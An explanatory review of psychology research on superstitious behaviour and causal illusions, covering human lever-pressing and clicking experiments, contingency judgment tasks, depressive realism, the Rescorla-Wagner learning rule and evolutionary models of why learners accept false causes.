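Skinner likened his pigeons to card players with lucky rituals, but he did not test people. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, came close to repeating his experiment with students. Twenty undergraduates each sat in a booth with three large levers and a counter. Whatever the student did, the counter gained a point every 30 or 60 seconds on average, at regular intervals for some students and irregular ones for others. A red lamp and a brief buzzer accompanied each point. Signals in three colors also appeared, with no consistent relation to the points or to the student's behavior. Ono did not ask the students to do anything in particular.

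Three of the 20 participants developed persistent superstitious behavior. One gave a lever a few short pulls and then a long one, another touched many things in the booth, and the third responded to the colored signals as if they mattered. Most of the others showed no consistent pattern.

That is a smaller share than the six of Skinner's eight pigeons. Students may care less about points on a counter than hungry pigeons care about grain. *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, Toledo and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which 40 students received points on a computer whether or not they responded. Students who could exchange their points for photocopy vouchers responded more than those who received only points. Better rewards might therefore have produced more superstition in Ono's booth. But all of his students received free points, so we don't know how many would have pulled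 levers or touched the furniture without them.

### Marbles from a clown

Young children seem to be more susceptible. In *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*, Wagner and Morris (1980) used a mechanical clown that dispensed marbles, which preschoolers could later trade for toys. Six children received a marble every 15 seconds and another six every 30 seconds, whatever they did. Wagner and Morris scored videotapes of the sessions for behaviors such as touching the clown and making faces. They found no difference between the two intervals, but with only six children in each group, they could easily have missed a modest one.

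They concluded that between a third and a half of the 12 children had become superstitious. Four others had a dominant behavior that was hard to classify, and three did very little of anything in particular, which leaves five clear cases. In their 1987 article, Wagner and Morris reported the share as more than half. If these were the same children, reclassifying two of the four doubtful cases would have been enough to produce a majority. Skinner's count of superstitious pigeons also depends on how doubtful cases are classified.

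It is also unclear whether the marbles caused the children to make faces at the clown. Wagner and Morris checked separately that the marbles worked as rewards, but a preschooler might make faces at a clown that dispensed nothing.

Sheehan, Van Reet and Bloom (2012), in *Measuring preschoolers' superstitious tendencies*, avoided the classification problem by choosing the response in advance. Children aged three to five tapped a computer to make a picture appear. On half the trials, an extra stimulus came on at a random moment before the picture, and the children tapped more while it was on. This resembles the sensory superstition Morse and Skinner reported in pigeons, except that the picture always followed the extra stimulus, so a child who expected the picture soon afterwards was not mistaken.

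### Useless presses alongside useful ones

People can also pick up useless responses while making one that works. In the task in Bruner and Revusky's (1961) *Collateral behavior in humans*, only one of several keys produced a reward, and only if the person waited long enough before pressing it. During the wait, people pressed the other keys, which did nothing.

This habit could form because a person who returns to the working key too soon gets nothing, but one who presses the other keys for a while first lets the delay run out, so the next press of the working key is rewarded. The presses on the other keys seem to have earned the reward, and in a sense they did, because they filled the time. The person's mistake, if there is one, is to think that those particular keys matter.

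Tierney, in a thesis on how animals and people time their responses, notes that several researchers believed such behavior helps to space the rewarded responses accurately. Few experiments had tested this idea. An experimenter could test it by locking the irrelevant keys. If the person then began pressing the working key too early, the useless presses had been helping them time the rewarded ones.

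*Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) describes a task that didn't require waiting between presses. One button was on a variable-interval schedule, so a reward became available at irregular moments, 30 seconds apart on average, and the next press on that button collected it. A second button never produced anything. Most participants pressed both, according to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez).

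Habits like this should be harder to lose than habits that form when rewards come regardless of what the person does. If one of Ono's students stopped pulling the lever, the points kept coming, and the student could notice that pulling it had no effect. In Catania and Cutts's task, a person who stopped pressing both buttons would earn nothing, which would seem to confirm that the routine worked. To discover the mistake, the person had to leave out the useless button while still pressing the other one, and there was little reason to try this while the whole routine kept producing rewards. The useless presses also did little harm, because an available reward waited until the person collected it.

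### What a changeover delay can show

Catania and Cutts thought that the useless presses persisted because rewards often followed them closely. Suppose someone alternates between the buttons, pressing one of them every second. When a reward becomes available, the next press on the working button collects it, so every reward comes one second after a press on the useless button. By Skinner's account, this should be enough to keep the useless pressing going.

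A changeover delay separates presses on the useless button from rewards. After the person switches from the useless button to the working one, presses on the working button earn nothing for a short time. If the delay is three seconds, no reward can come within three seconds of a useless press. When Catania and Cutts introduced such a delay, the participants who had been pressing the useless button did so less or stopped.

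This is the best evidence for accidental reinforcement in people, because the useless button was equally useless before and after the change. But the delay also meant that switching between buttons could lose people rewards. The person in the example, who switches every second, would never earn another reward under a three-second delay. People might have given up the useless button because pressing it now lost them rewards, not because rewards no longer came right after they pressed it. A better comparison would withhold rewards just as often, but at moments unrelated to the useless presses. If people then kept pressing the useless button, the loss of close pairing between press and reward would more likely explain why they gave it up under the delay.

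Ingvarsson and Fernandez instead object that Catania and Cutts had to assume that reward caused the presses on the second button. Rewarding one response may also bring out similar ones, and a person who has learned to press one button is likely to press another beside it. The delay shows at most what kept people pressing the second button, not what made them start.

Some of Catania and Cutts's other participants developed "complex superstitions" even though they had the changeover delay from the start of the session. The delay cannot prevent a longer sequence from ending in reward. Someone might press the useless button twice, then press the working button until a reward comes, and conclude that the two useless presses helped produce it. For accidental reinforcement to explain this, a reward would have to strengthen responses from several seconds earlier, as in Killeen and Pellón's account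 of drinking in rats. A person who remembers the sequence as a rule can connect its beginning with its end without this effect.

### Instructions and private rules

An experimenter who seats a person in front of a button implies that the button does something, and the instructions often strengthen that impression. Heltzer and Vyse (1994), in *Intermittent Consequences and Problem Solving*, asked three groups of college students to work out how they were earning points. Their task rewarded certain sequences of responses, so there was a rule to find. Benvenuti and colleagues gave much the same instruction to people whose points did not depend on what they did.

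Ten of these people worked alone, and each could click on a colored rectangle on a computer screen. Points arrived at irregular times while the rectangle was one color, regardless of the clicks, and no points came while it was another color. Each color appeared four times per session, for 45 seconds at a time. Everyone completed three sessions of about six and a half minutes each.

All ten people clicked at first, but eight slowed down over the three sessions, and the median rate fell by about a third. Their confidence that they controlled the points fell faster, from a median rating of 5 out of 10 after the first session to zero after the second and third. The instruction had led them to look for a rule, and most of them seem to have realized fairly quickly that clicking didn't earn points.

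Twenty minutes is much shorter than the weeks of sessions in the later pigeon experiments. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubts that those experiments replicate Skinner's, because they emphasize behavior that has already stabilized. On that view, it is reasonable to look for superstition in people during the first few minutes. Benvenuti and colleagues did find some then, but it didn't last in most of the people who worked alone.

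Some people adopt a rule that an observer would never notice. In a 2003 experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, students tried to keep the word "good" on a screen or the word "bad" off it, but a timer controlled both words. The students who saw "bad" rarely or never were the most confident that they had found a method. Hori and Numata report in *Superstitious Behavior Is Influenced by the Duration of Outcomes More Than by Their Polarity* (2018, title translated from Japanese) that later attempts to replicate this difference between the two words have had mixed results.

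In two earlier experiments by Hori and Numata with the same kind of task, 28 participants rated their control at 5 or more out of 7, and 24 of them had pressed the key fewer than four times a minute. These people reported that they had kept the word on or off the screen by *not* pressing. Most of the time the screen was in the state they wanted, so not pressing seemed to work.

A researcher who counted only key presses would have recorded no superstition in these 24 people. Some of Ono's 17 less consistent students could have been sitting still for the same reason. Behavior analysts have trouble with this case because they traditionally hold that anything a dead man can do is not behavior. Hori and Numata point out that on this view the participants must have learned to do something else, such as resting a hand in the lap, and that only video could show it. The participants' own, simpler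 account was that they had formed a rule against pressing the key.

### Learning a superstition from someone else

People can also acquire a superstition before they experience any coincidence. In 1989, Morris and two colleagues told three preschool children that a response would bring rewards. In fact, the rewards came regardless of what the children did, at irregular intervals of about 15 seconds in one part of each session and not at all in another. Two of the three children kept responding during these rewards for more than 20 sessions. The researchers then showed five other children a videotape of one child responding, and two of the five kept responding for more than 15 sessions. Another ten children received the same rewards without the instructions or the videotape, and they generally didn't respond.

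If chance pairings could readily create the response, some of these ten children should have picked it up. They rarely responded, so the rewards had almost nothing to strengthen. The children who did respond had started because an adult told them to or because they had watched another child.

The free rewards still mattered once the instructions or the videotape had started the response, because these children did not keep responding in the part of the session without rewards. Skinner could say that chance pairings with reward maintained the response. But one would also expect this pattern from a child who had been told that the response worked and could see that it apparently did in one part of the session.

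Benvenuti and colleagues extended this idea to chains of adults. The first person in each chain was a confederate of the experimenters, who clicked on the rectangle only while the free points were coming. The first participant watched for one session and then took over while the next participant watched, and so on. The study had two chains of six participants and two of eight.

In the two shorter chains, all but one of the 12 participants copied the confederate's pattern exactly, clicking during the color that came with points and stopping during the other. The exception, the last person in one chain, clicked during both colors. Participants in one of these chains also gave instructions to their successors, but the pattern was passed on about as well in the other, where people only watched.

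In the two longer chains, the experimenters changed the colors each time a new person took over, and all 16 participants clicked whether or not points were coming. In both kinds of chain, later participants tended to click faster.

Benvenuti and colleagues found that people in the chains responded much more than people working alone, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Each person worked while the next participant watched, and being watched might encourage anyone to keep clicking. Session lengths also differed between groups. The statistical tests treated the 28 people in the chains as independent, although each had learned from the one before, so in some respects the experiment had only four cases.

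The design also helped the superstition survive, because a ritual can last indefinitely in a group if its members always pass it on before they have time to doubt it. Each person in a chain worked for only one session of three to six minutes and then left, whereas the people who worked alone had mostly lost confidence in clicking by the end of their second session.

The table compares what people had heard or seen beforehand with how many of them responded persistently when the rewards were free.

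| People | What they had heard or seen | Who responded persistently |
|---|---|---|
| Ono's students | No request to do anything | 3 of 20 |
| Wagner and Morris's preschoolers | A request to collect marbles | 5 of 12 clearly, 4 doubtful |
| Preschoolers in 1989, comparison group | Nothing about a response | Few or none of 10 |
| Preschoolers in 1989 | An adult's statement that a response was needed | 2 of 3 |
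| Preschoolers in 1989 | A videotape of another child responding | 2 of 5 |
| Benvenuti and colleagues' solo participants | A request to find out how to earn points | All clicked at first, but 8 of 10 slowed down |
| Benvenuti and colleagues' chains | A live demonstration | All 28, for one short session each |

The researchers used small groups, different tasks and different standards for persistence. Still, people seldom invented a lasting response when nobody had suggested one. The main exception is the children with the clown, whose behavior was also the hardest to score.

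### Chance pairing or a mistaken guess?

When a reward happens to follow a response, the coincidence could affect a person in two ways. It might strengthen the response directly, as Skinner thought it did in pigeons, whether or not the person noticed. Or the person might take it as evidence for a guess, act on that guess, and perhaps abandon it later. Ingvarsson and Fernandez consider the second explanation at least as plausible, because people have long experience of following rules and readily make up their own to explain a coincidence. They conclude that the human experiments don't provide convincing evidence of accidental reinforcement.

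Benvenuti and colleagues' solo participants provide a partial test. They received points only while the rectangle was one of its two colors. If chance pairings were strengthening the clicks, people should have come to click more during that color, as pigeons do when a signal tells them that food is available. Most clicked about equally during the two colors, and the 16 people in the chains with changing colors also clicked during both. The sessions were short, and more time might have produced a difference. But nearly all the people in the other two chains, who received the same kind of points in sessions that were no longer, clicked during only one color, evidently because they had seen someone else do it.

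The belief that not pressing worked is also easier to explain as a guess than by Skinner's account. In his account, the coincidences would have to strengthen some unrecorded movement, while a person who is trying out ideas will naturally try doing nothing.

The effect of the changeover delay is still the best evidence for Skinner's account. Useless presses fell when rewards no longer followed them closely, as he would have predicted. But someone guessing what produces the rewards also relies on timing, because a reward that arrives one second after a press looks more like its result than one that arrives several seconds later. Closeness in time therefore probably matters to people, but the finding doesn't show whether it works by making them believe that the presses produce rewards.

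A more decisive experiment would truthfully tell half the participants that a timer delivers the points and that nothing they do will change this. If reinforcement strengthens behavior directly, some of the informed participants should still repeat whatever they were doing when a point arrived. If only the uninformed participants became superstitious, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation.

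A person who keeps clicking a mouse for points may not believe that clicking earns them. In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023) trained six pigeons to peck one of two keys to report whether they had caused an event. The birds' errors were biased toward reporting that they had caused it only when they already favored the key for that answer. The researchers conclude that behavior can depart from the real contingency because the animal is biased, not only because it has failed to learn the contingency. A student with nothing else to do could suspect that the points are free and still keep clicking, because a useless click takes almost no effort and missing a real way to earn points might be worse.

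## Why do people believe they control outcomes they do not?

Psychologists usually use the contingency judgment task to measure what people believe about their control, not just what they do. In a common version, the participant plays a doctor testing a new drug on a series of patients. The participant decides whether to give each patient the drug, sees whether that patient recovers, and at the end rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In a passive version, participants only watch which patients get the drug. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reports that a session usually has 40 to 50 patients.

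The experimenter makes recovery equally likely with and without the drug, so ΔP is zero and the correct rating is 0. A participant who gives a higher rating has a causal illusion, called an illusion of control when the supposed cause is the participant's own action.

### Judging control by success

Jenkins and Ward used two buttons instead of a drug. In their first experiment, employees of a telephone company pressed one button on each of 60 trials and saw either "score" or "no score". Jenkins and Ward told them that some problems might allow no control. The table shows the median ratings of the ten people who pressed the buttons and were trying to score as often as possible.

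| Chance of a score, one button | Chance of a score, other button | ΔP | Median rating of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 55 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 55 |

Participants in Jenkins and Ward's experiment gave their highest rating of control to a problem in which they scored often but their choice of button made no difference. Across everyone in the experiment, including people who only watched someone else press, ratings correlated at .70 with the number of successes. Once Jenkins and Ward accounted for successes, the ratings had almost no relation to how much the choice of button actually affected scoring.

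Poor memory doesn't explain this. People who kept written records did no better, and students in the second experiment made the same mistake when they saw the results of imaginary problems as a table of counts. Those who had been working for scores gave a median rating of 77 to a problem with 48 successes and a ΔP of zero, but only 50 to one with 40 successes and a ΔP of 0.7.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) adapts the task for language models by describing 20 to 100 trials in words and asking for a rating from 0 to 100. Much like the students with their table, a model given every trial as text doesn't have to remember the evidence, so a high rating would be a mistake in weighing it.

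Jenkins and Ward suggested that people judge their control by comparing their successes with the number they would expect without any control, which they assume is zero. This assumption is usually sensible. Lights, for example, rarely come on unless someone flips a switch. But it misleads people when the outcome would often happen anyway.

Their participants had to press one button or the other, though, so they never saw what happened if they did nothing. Jenkins and Ward thought people might judge better if they could compare acting with not acting, and later research supports them. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that ratings of control respond to quite small changes in ΔP. But even when ΔP is zero, ratings are higher if the outcome is frequent.

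### Would you give up your lottery ticket?

Langer introduced the phrase "illusion of control" in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) to mean an unjustifiably high expectation of personal success. She predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance with features of games of skill, such as competition or choice. To test competition, she had people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous opponent. To test choice, an experimenter sold lottery tickets in workplaces and let only some buyers choose theirs. Those who had chosen were about twice as likely to refuse to sell their ticket back, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

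Clark and Wohl (2021) describe a later study in Langer's series, in which some people learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange each ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers gradually, 64 percent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others.

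Refusing to trade a ticket for one with better odds is more convincing evidence of a belief in control than a rating, because the person gives up a better chance of winning. But people might keep a ticket because they have become attached to it or would hate to see it win after they gave it up. Neither reason requires a belief in control, although the people who learned their numbers gradually were also more confident of winning.

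The evidence that having a choice causes an illusion of control has weakened. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected a robust effect but concluded that choice rarely causes the illusion in well-controlled experiments. They attribute the effects that do appear to people who already believed that the equivalent options were different. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) discusses four experiments from 1995 that tried to replicate Langer's findings and concludes that the illusion is less robust than her paper implied. The contingency judgment task is more direct because participants report what effect they think an action has.

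### Frequent outcomes and frequent action

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a green light. On each trial, students could press the button or not. When pressing had no effect, they were more likely to overestimate their control if the light came on often, as *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* recounts. Psychologists call this the outcome-density effect and have found it in many other tasks. In two experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people rated their control over a light bulb higher when it lit up more often.

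The other strong influence is how often the person acts, and its effect is called the action-density effect. Suppose three quarters of patients recover whether or not they get the drug, and three doctors each see 40 patients.

| Patients treated | Treated, recovered | Treated, not recovered | Untreated, recovered | Untreated, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
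| 4 | 3 | 1 | 27 | 9 |

ΔP is zero for all three doctors. But the doctor who treats 36 patients sees 27 of them recover and has only four untreated patients for comparison. If the drug worked and only half of untreated patients recovered, there would still be a nearly one in three chance that at least three of those four recovered, so this doctor can hardly tell a useless drug from a good one. Under the same assumption, the doctor with 20 untreated patients would have only about a 2 percent chance of seeing 15 or more recover, so a ΔP of zero is good evidence that the drug is useless.

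The busy doctor has too little information to be certain, but that doesn't explain why the error should favor the drug. With four untreated patients, chance will sometimes make a useless drug look helpful and sometimes harmful. A scale from 0 to 100 can't record harm, so chance could raise the average rating somewhat. But people give high ratings even when chance creates no difference between the groups. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) cites an experiment with 48 cases, 36 of which included the supposed cause. The outcome occurred at exactly the same rate with the cause as without it, yet only 3 percent of participants gave a rating of zero, and 87 percent gave 50 or more.

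People who already believe in a drug will give it more often, so a link between giving the drug and believing in it doesn't show which comes first. Matute and colleagues therefore gave some participants a large supply of the drug and others a small one, and the larger supply led to a stronger illusion. The amount of the drug mattered more than whether participants treated patients themselves or only watched. In another experiment by the same group, people who watched someone else's choices and results developed about as strong an illusion as the person choosing. This is hard to explain if the illusion mainly protects people's self-esteem.

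The researchers also compared a useless drug that had side effects with one that had none. People gave the drug without side effects more often and believed more strongly that it worked. Matute and colleagues think this helps explain why alternative medicine is popular, since people will take a harmless pill often and for complaints that usually get better anyway. They report that alternative practitioners provide 40 percent of primary care for back pain in the United States.

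### Are depressed people better judges of control?

Alloy and Abramson's study is best known for finding that depressed students judged their control quite accurately in all four experiments. Nondepressed students overestimated their control over frequent or desirable outcomes. Other researchers named this pattern "depressive realism", although the depressed students had only mild symptoms.

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, suggested that depressed people act less and so learn more about what happens when they do nothing. In their first study, 49 students tried to make a flash reappear on a screen by pressing the space bar. A computer program controlled the flashes and made 38 of the 50 come quickly, which the instructions described as success. Students with more depressive symptoms pressed on fewer trials, and students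 who pressed less rated their control lower. Once the researchers accounted for how often students pressed, depressive symptoms no longer predicted the ratings.

Their second study used the same task with 198 internet users. The researchers told some to press on half the trials and encouraged the others to press often. Depressive symptoms now predicted neither pressing nor ratings, as their explanation requires. But the evidence that pressing changed people's beliefs is weaker. The two groups pressed on 48 and 65 percent of trials and gave average ratings of 26 and 31, respectively. The difference in ratings was about as large as its standard error. People who pressed more gave higher ratings, but they may have pressed more because they thought it worked.

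Depressive realism, the idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately than others do, may be weaker than these studies assumed. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports no evidence for it in preregistered studies with samples of 246 and 134 people. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more symptoms in the first sample overestimated their control, while symptoms did not predict any bias in the second.

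A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objects that the team repeated only one of the four experiments from 1979, the one with the least robust results. She says that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions, and she rejects the broad claim that depressed people see the world more accurately. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, patients had more depressive symptoms than the comparison group but were just as susceptible to the outcome-density effect.

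### A learning rule that predicts a temporary illusion

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for learning from surprise that can produce a causal illusion without any special preference for the drug. On each trial, the change in the strength of the link between a cue and the outcome is

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which is how strongly the learner expects the outcome. The difference, λ − ΣV, is the surprise. The learning rate α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on how noticeable the outcome is.

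The drug competes for credit with the background, which is everything that is the same for every patient. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, simulated the task with α at 0.4 for the drug and 0.2 for the background, and β at 0.6. When present, the drug therefore gains or loses 24 percent of the surprise, and the background 12 percent. The table applies the rule to six hypothetical patients.

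| Patient | Expected | Surprise | Drug strength afterward | Background strength afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treated, recovers | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2. Treated, recovers | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 3. Untreated, recovers | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 4. Treated, does not recover | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 5. Treated, recovers | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 6. Untreated, recovers | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

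The drug ends with a strength of 0.36, although three of the four treated patients recovered and so did both untreated ones. When the third patient recovers without the drug, only the background gains strength. The drug then gains less from later recoveries, as with the pigeon that had come to expect food from its cage. A stronger background also makes failures more surprising, so the drug loses more strength when a treated patient doesn't recover.

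If three quarters of patients recover whether or not they take the drug, the background's strength eventually settles around 0.75. The background then accounts for all the recoveries, so the drug's strength settles around zero.

The rule also predicts how long the illusion should last. If three quarters of patients get the drug and three quarters recover, the drug's strength, averaged over random orders of patients, peaks at about 0.41 around the ninth patient. It then falls to about 0.20 after 48 patients and almost to zero after 288. If only half get the drug, its strength after 48 patients is about 0.10, because the learner has seen more untreated patients and so learned more about the background. If only a quarter of patients recover, all these figures are a third as large. The rule therefore predicts that both density effects will appear during learning and then fade.

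### Do coincidences count for more?

Barberia and colleagues tested whether the illusion fades with longer training by showing 150 psychology students the records of fictitious patients, some of whom had taken a drug. Half the students rated the drug after 48 patients and half after 288. In each set of 48, 36 patients took the drug and 12 did not, and three-quarters recovered in both cases. Average ratings were about the same after 48 patients as after 288. The data were roughly five times as likely if the length of training made no difference as if it did, which the researchers consider moderate evidence that it made none.

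This fits better with a second explanation, in which people give extra weight to cases where the cause and outcome occur together. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose someone gives the drug two points for each treated patient who recovers and one for each untreated patient who doesn't. They subtract one point for each treated patient who doesn't recover and one for each untreated patient who does, then divide the total by the number of patients.

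| 48 patients | Score for a useless drug |
|---|---|
| 36 treated, three quarters recover | 0.81 |
| 24 treated, three quarters recover | 0.38 |
| 36 treated, one quarter recover | −0.06 |

This method also produces both density effects. But it gives the same scores for 288 patients as for 48 in the same proportions, because more evidence doesn't correct a mistake in how someone weighs it.

A supporter of the Rescorla–Wagner rule could reply that the students stopped learning early, so their ratings after 288 patients reflected what they had learned from the first few dozen. *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* makes this more plausible, and also cites experiments consistent with a temporary illusion. So the rule may describe how the illusion begins, even though people don't keep learning as steadily as the rule predicts.

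The students who had rated the drug after 48 patients then watched the other 240, rating it again after every 48. Their average rating fell slightly, but when García-Arch and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings, they found that the illusion had stayed about as strong in 59 percent of the students and steadily weakened in the other 41 percent. They found similar patterns in two further studies, the second with a nationally representative British sample. In that second study, participants could later choose when to introduce the supposed cause. Those whose illusions had weakened introduced it less often, and so saw more of what happened without it.

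The statistical method sorts people into groups, so it doesn't prove that there are two distinct kinds of learner. Still, the results suggest that a single learning rule with one set of settings is unlikely to describe everyone.

### Can people learn to avoid the illusion?

Barberia and colleagues repeatedly asked students how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many would recover without it. They think these questions helped some students judge the drug better. Students' estimates for untreated patients rose during the task, while their estimates for treated patients stayed about the same. The students may have learned from the questions that untreated patients mattered.

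Showing people examples did less to improve their judgments. Before the test, Jenkins and Ward showed some students a problem with frequent successes and no control, and told them that the correct rating was zero. These students no longer based their ratings on successes, but their ratings still didn't follow the real contingency. Statistics courses didn't help much either. Of the 102 people in the three experiments, 19 had taken at least one college statistics course, and their ratings showed the same pattern as everyone else's.

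Matute and colleagues recommend telling people to act on only about half the trials and compare the results with and without the action. They report that participants given this advice have accurately recognized when their actions made no difference to the outcome, although the small difference between Blanco and colleagues' two groups suggests that the advice doesn't always have much effect. The advice works partly by changing the person's goal from getting the outcome to testing the cause. More general lessons in scientific method may also help, but *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports only some protection.

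Someone in pain may be unwilling to skip half their pills to find out whether they work. But people can learn by watching others, so Matute and colleagues suggest that health campaigns show how often people recover without a useless remedy. Advertisements for such remedies usually show only the customers who took the product and got better.

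## Could superstition be the price of a good way of learning?

A person in pain who keeps taking a useless pill may be making a reasonable bet. If the pill is cheap and relief would help a lot, even a small chance that it works can justify taking it. Several biologists have argued on similar grounds that superstition is a side effect of learning well. An animal has to act before it can be sure what causes what, so it will sometimes treat an event that did nothing as a cause and sometimes miss a real cause. If missing a real cause does much more harm than accepting a false one, an animal that follows the best available rule will accept some false causes.

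### When is a doubtful link worth acting on?

Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, reduce the argument to one inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the link is real and *b* the benefit of acting if it is. Let *c* be the cost of acting, which the animal pays either way. On average, acting gains the animal *pb* − *c*, and doing nothing gains it zero. It should therefore act when

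*pb* > *c*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. Foster and Kokko compare this to a mixture of Hamilton's rule and Pascal's wager. Hamilton's rule says when natural selection favors helping a relative at a cost to oneself, and Pascal's wager says that a small chance of an enormous reward can justify belief in God.

Inside Science, a news service, illustrates the model with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass, guesses that it is a cat and dives underground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mouse loses 1 unit of feeding each time it dives and that escaping a cat is worth 200 units. It should then dive whenever the chance of a cat is above 1/200, or 0.5 percent. If cats cause two in every 100 rustles, it should dive every time, although 98 of every 100 dives will be unnecessary. If cats cause only one rustle in 500, it should keep eating.

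This mouse is wrong most of the time, but cats do sometimes cause the rustles. Skinner's pigeon turned in circles, which never brought grain. Foster and Kokko account for links that are never real by considering an animal that can't assess every pair of events separately. Suppose that half of the 100 rustles come from the grass and half from branches in the wind, and that both cats are in the grass.

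| What the mouse does | Dives | Dives with no cat | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every rustle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dives at every rustle | 100 | 98 | 300 |
| Dives only at rustles in the grass | 50 | 48 | 350 |

Telling the two sounds apart would gain the mouse another 50 units. If doing so would take more than 50 units' worth of time and attention, the mouse does best to dive at the sound of a branch as well, even though that sound has never come from a cat.

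### How strict should a learner be?

In the inequality, *p* is given, but an animal has to estimate it from coincidences. Beck and Forstmeier (2007), in *Superstition and belief as inevitable by-products of an adaptive learning strategy*, compare the animal to a scientist running a statistical test, who decides in advance how unlikely a coincidence must be before accepting it as a real effect. A more lenient standard means accepting more false causes, which they call superstition, and a stricter one means missing more real causes, which they call ignorance.

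The argument has no equations, but a hypothetical example shows how it works. A learner meets 1,000 coincidences, of which 100 reflect real causes. A lenient standard accepts 80 of the real causes and 45 of the 900 false ones. A strict standard accepts 50 of the real causes and 9 of the false ones.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Real causes missed | 20 | 50 |
| False causes credited | 45 | 9 |
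| Total cost if a miss costs 10 and a false cause costs 1 | 245 | 509 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false cause costs 10 | 470 | 140 |

The lenient learner does better when missing a real cause is very harmful, even though more than a third of the causes it credits are false. If crediting a false cause is very harmful, the strict learner does better.

Beck and Forstmeier add that a learner should compare a new coincidence with its previous experience. A pigeon that has found most of its food by searching and pecking, for example, has more reason to think that pecking produced the food than that hopping did. They think people go further and ask whether the supposed cause could physically produce the effect. In their view, superstition is a by-product of looking for patterns, while belief, including religious belief that disadvantages the believer, is a by-product of wanting to know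 how the patterns work.

The argument shows that a learner relying on coincidences can't avoid both kinds of error. But it doesn't establish how many false causes an animal should accept, so almost any amount of superstition would be consistent with it.

### When is it worth finding out?

An animal can also test a doubtful link by leaving out the action and seeing what happens. Abbott and Sherratt (2011) include this possibility in *The evolution of superstition through optimal use of incomplete information*. Their model individual starts with a prior belief, an estimate made before it has any evidence from the present situation. It then repeatedly chooses whether to perform the action and updates its estimate from the results. Even an individual that uses its evidence as well as possible can end up with a superstition. This is most likely when the action's drawbacks are small compared with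 its expected benefit and the prior belief favors the link.

Suppose a learner performs a ritual before each meal. The ritual takes 1 unit of effort, and a meal is worth 20 units of effort. Either the ritual produces the meal or the meal would come anyway, and skipping the ritual once will show which. If the ritual works, the learner loses one meal by skipping it. If it doesn't, the learner saves 1 unit of effort at that meal and at every later one.

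Skipping the ritual once loses the learner *pb* − *c* on average. The learner then gains an average of (1 − *p*)*c* on each later occasion, because there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it can safely drop the ritual.

| Estimated chance that the ritual works | Average loss from skipping once | Later occasions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | About 1 |
| 50% | 9 | 18 |
| 90% | 17 | 170 |

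A learner who thinks the ritual has an even chance of working and expects only ten more meals should keep performing it without finding out whether it works. Testing the ritual risks more missed meals if meals are unreliable, because the learner has to skip it several times to distinguish its effect from chance.

A superstition should therefore survive most easily when a lot is at risk and there are few chances to test it. A pigeon fed every 15 seconds is in nearly the opposite position. It risks only one small meal by standing still, and it can use what it learns hundreds of times. It also gets a test whenever it happens to leave out the response and the food comes anyway. The argument can explain why a hungry pigeon might repeat a movement after one or two coincidences. It does not explain as easily why Neuringer's pigeons kept pecking a key for some 50 sessions in which food came regardless.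 A response that takes very little effort is a partial exception, since the bird would save little effort by dropping it.

### Did my peck do that?

The argument assumes that animals can require more or less evidence depending on the consequences of being wrong. Killeen tested something close to this in *Superstition: A matter of bias, not detectability* (1978). Valente's *Temporal Influences on the Perception of Causality in Pigeons* (1981) describes the procedure. Four pigeons pecked a lit center key while a computer generated electronic pulses at the same rate as the bird was pecking. Each peck and each pulse had a 5 percent chance of turning off the center key and lighting two side keys. The bird then reported the cause by pecking the right key for its own peck or the left key for the computer. A correct answer could earn food, and a wrong one brought a short blackout.

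The main clue was timing, because the lights changed at once if a peck caused the change, but usually some time after the last peck if a pulse caused it. Killeen's pigeons answered correctly on 80 to 90 percent of trials. According to Inside Science, they did as well as people he asked to make the same judgment.

Killeen then varied how much food each correct answer brought. The birds gave an answer more often when it brought more food. Valente reports that this effect was strongest when the change came immediately or almost immediately after a peck, which is when the evidence was least clear.

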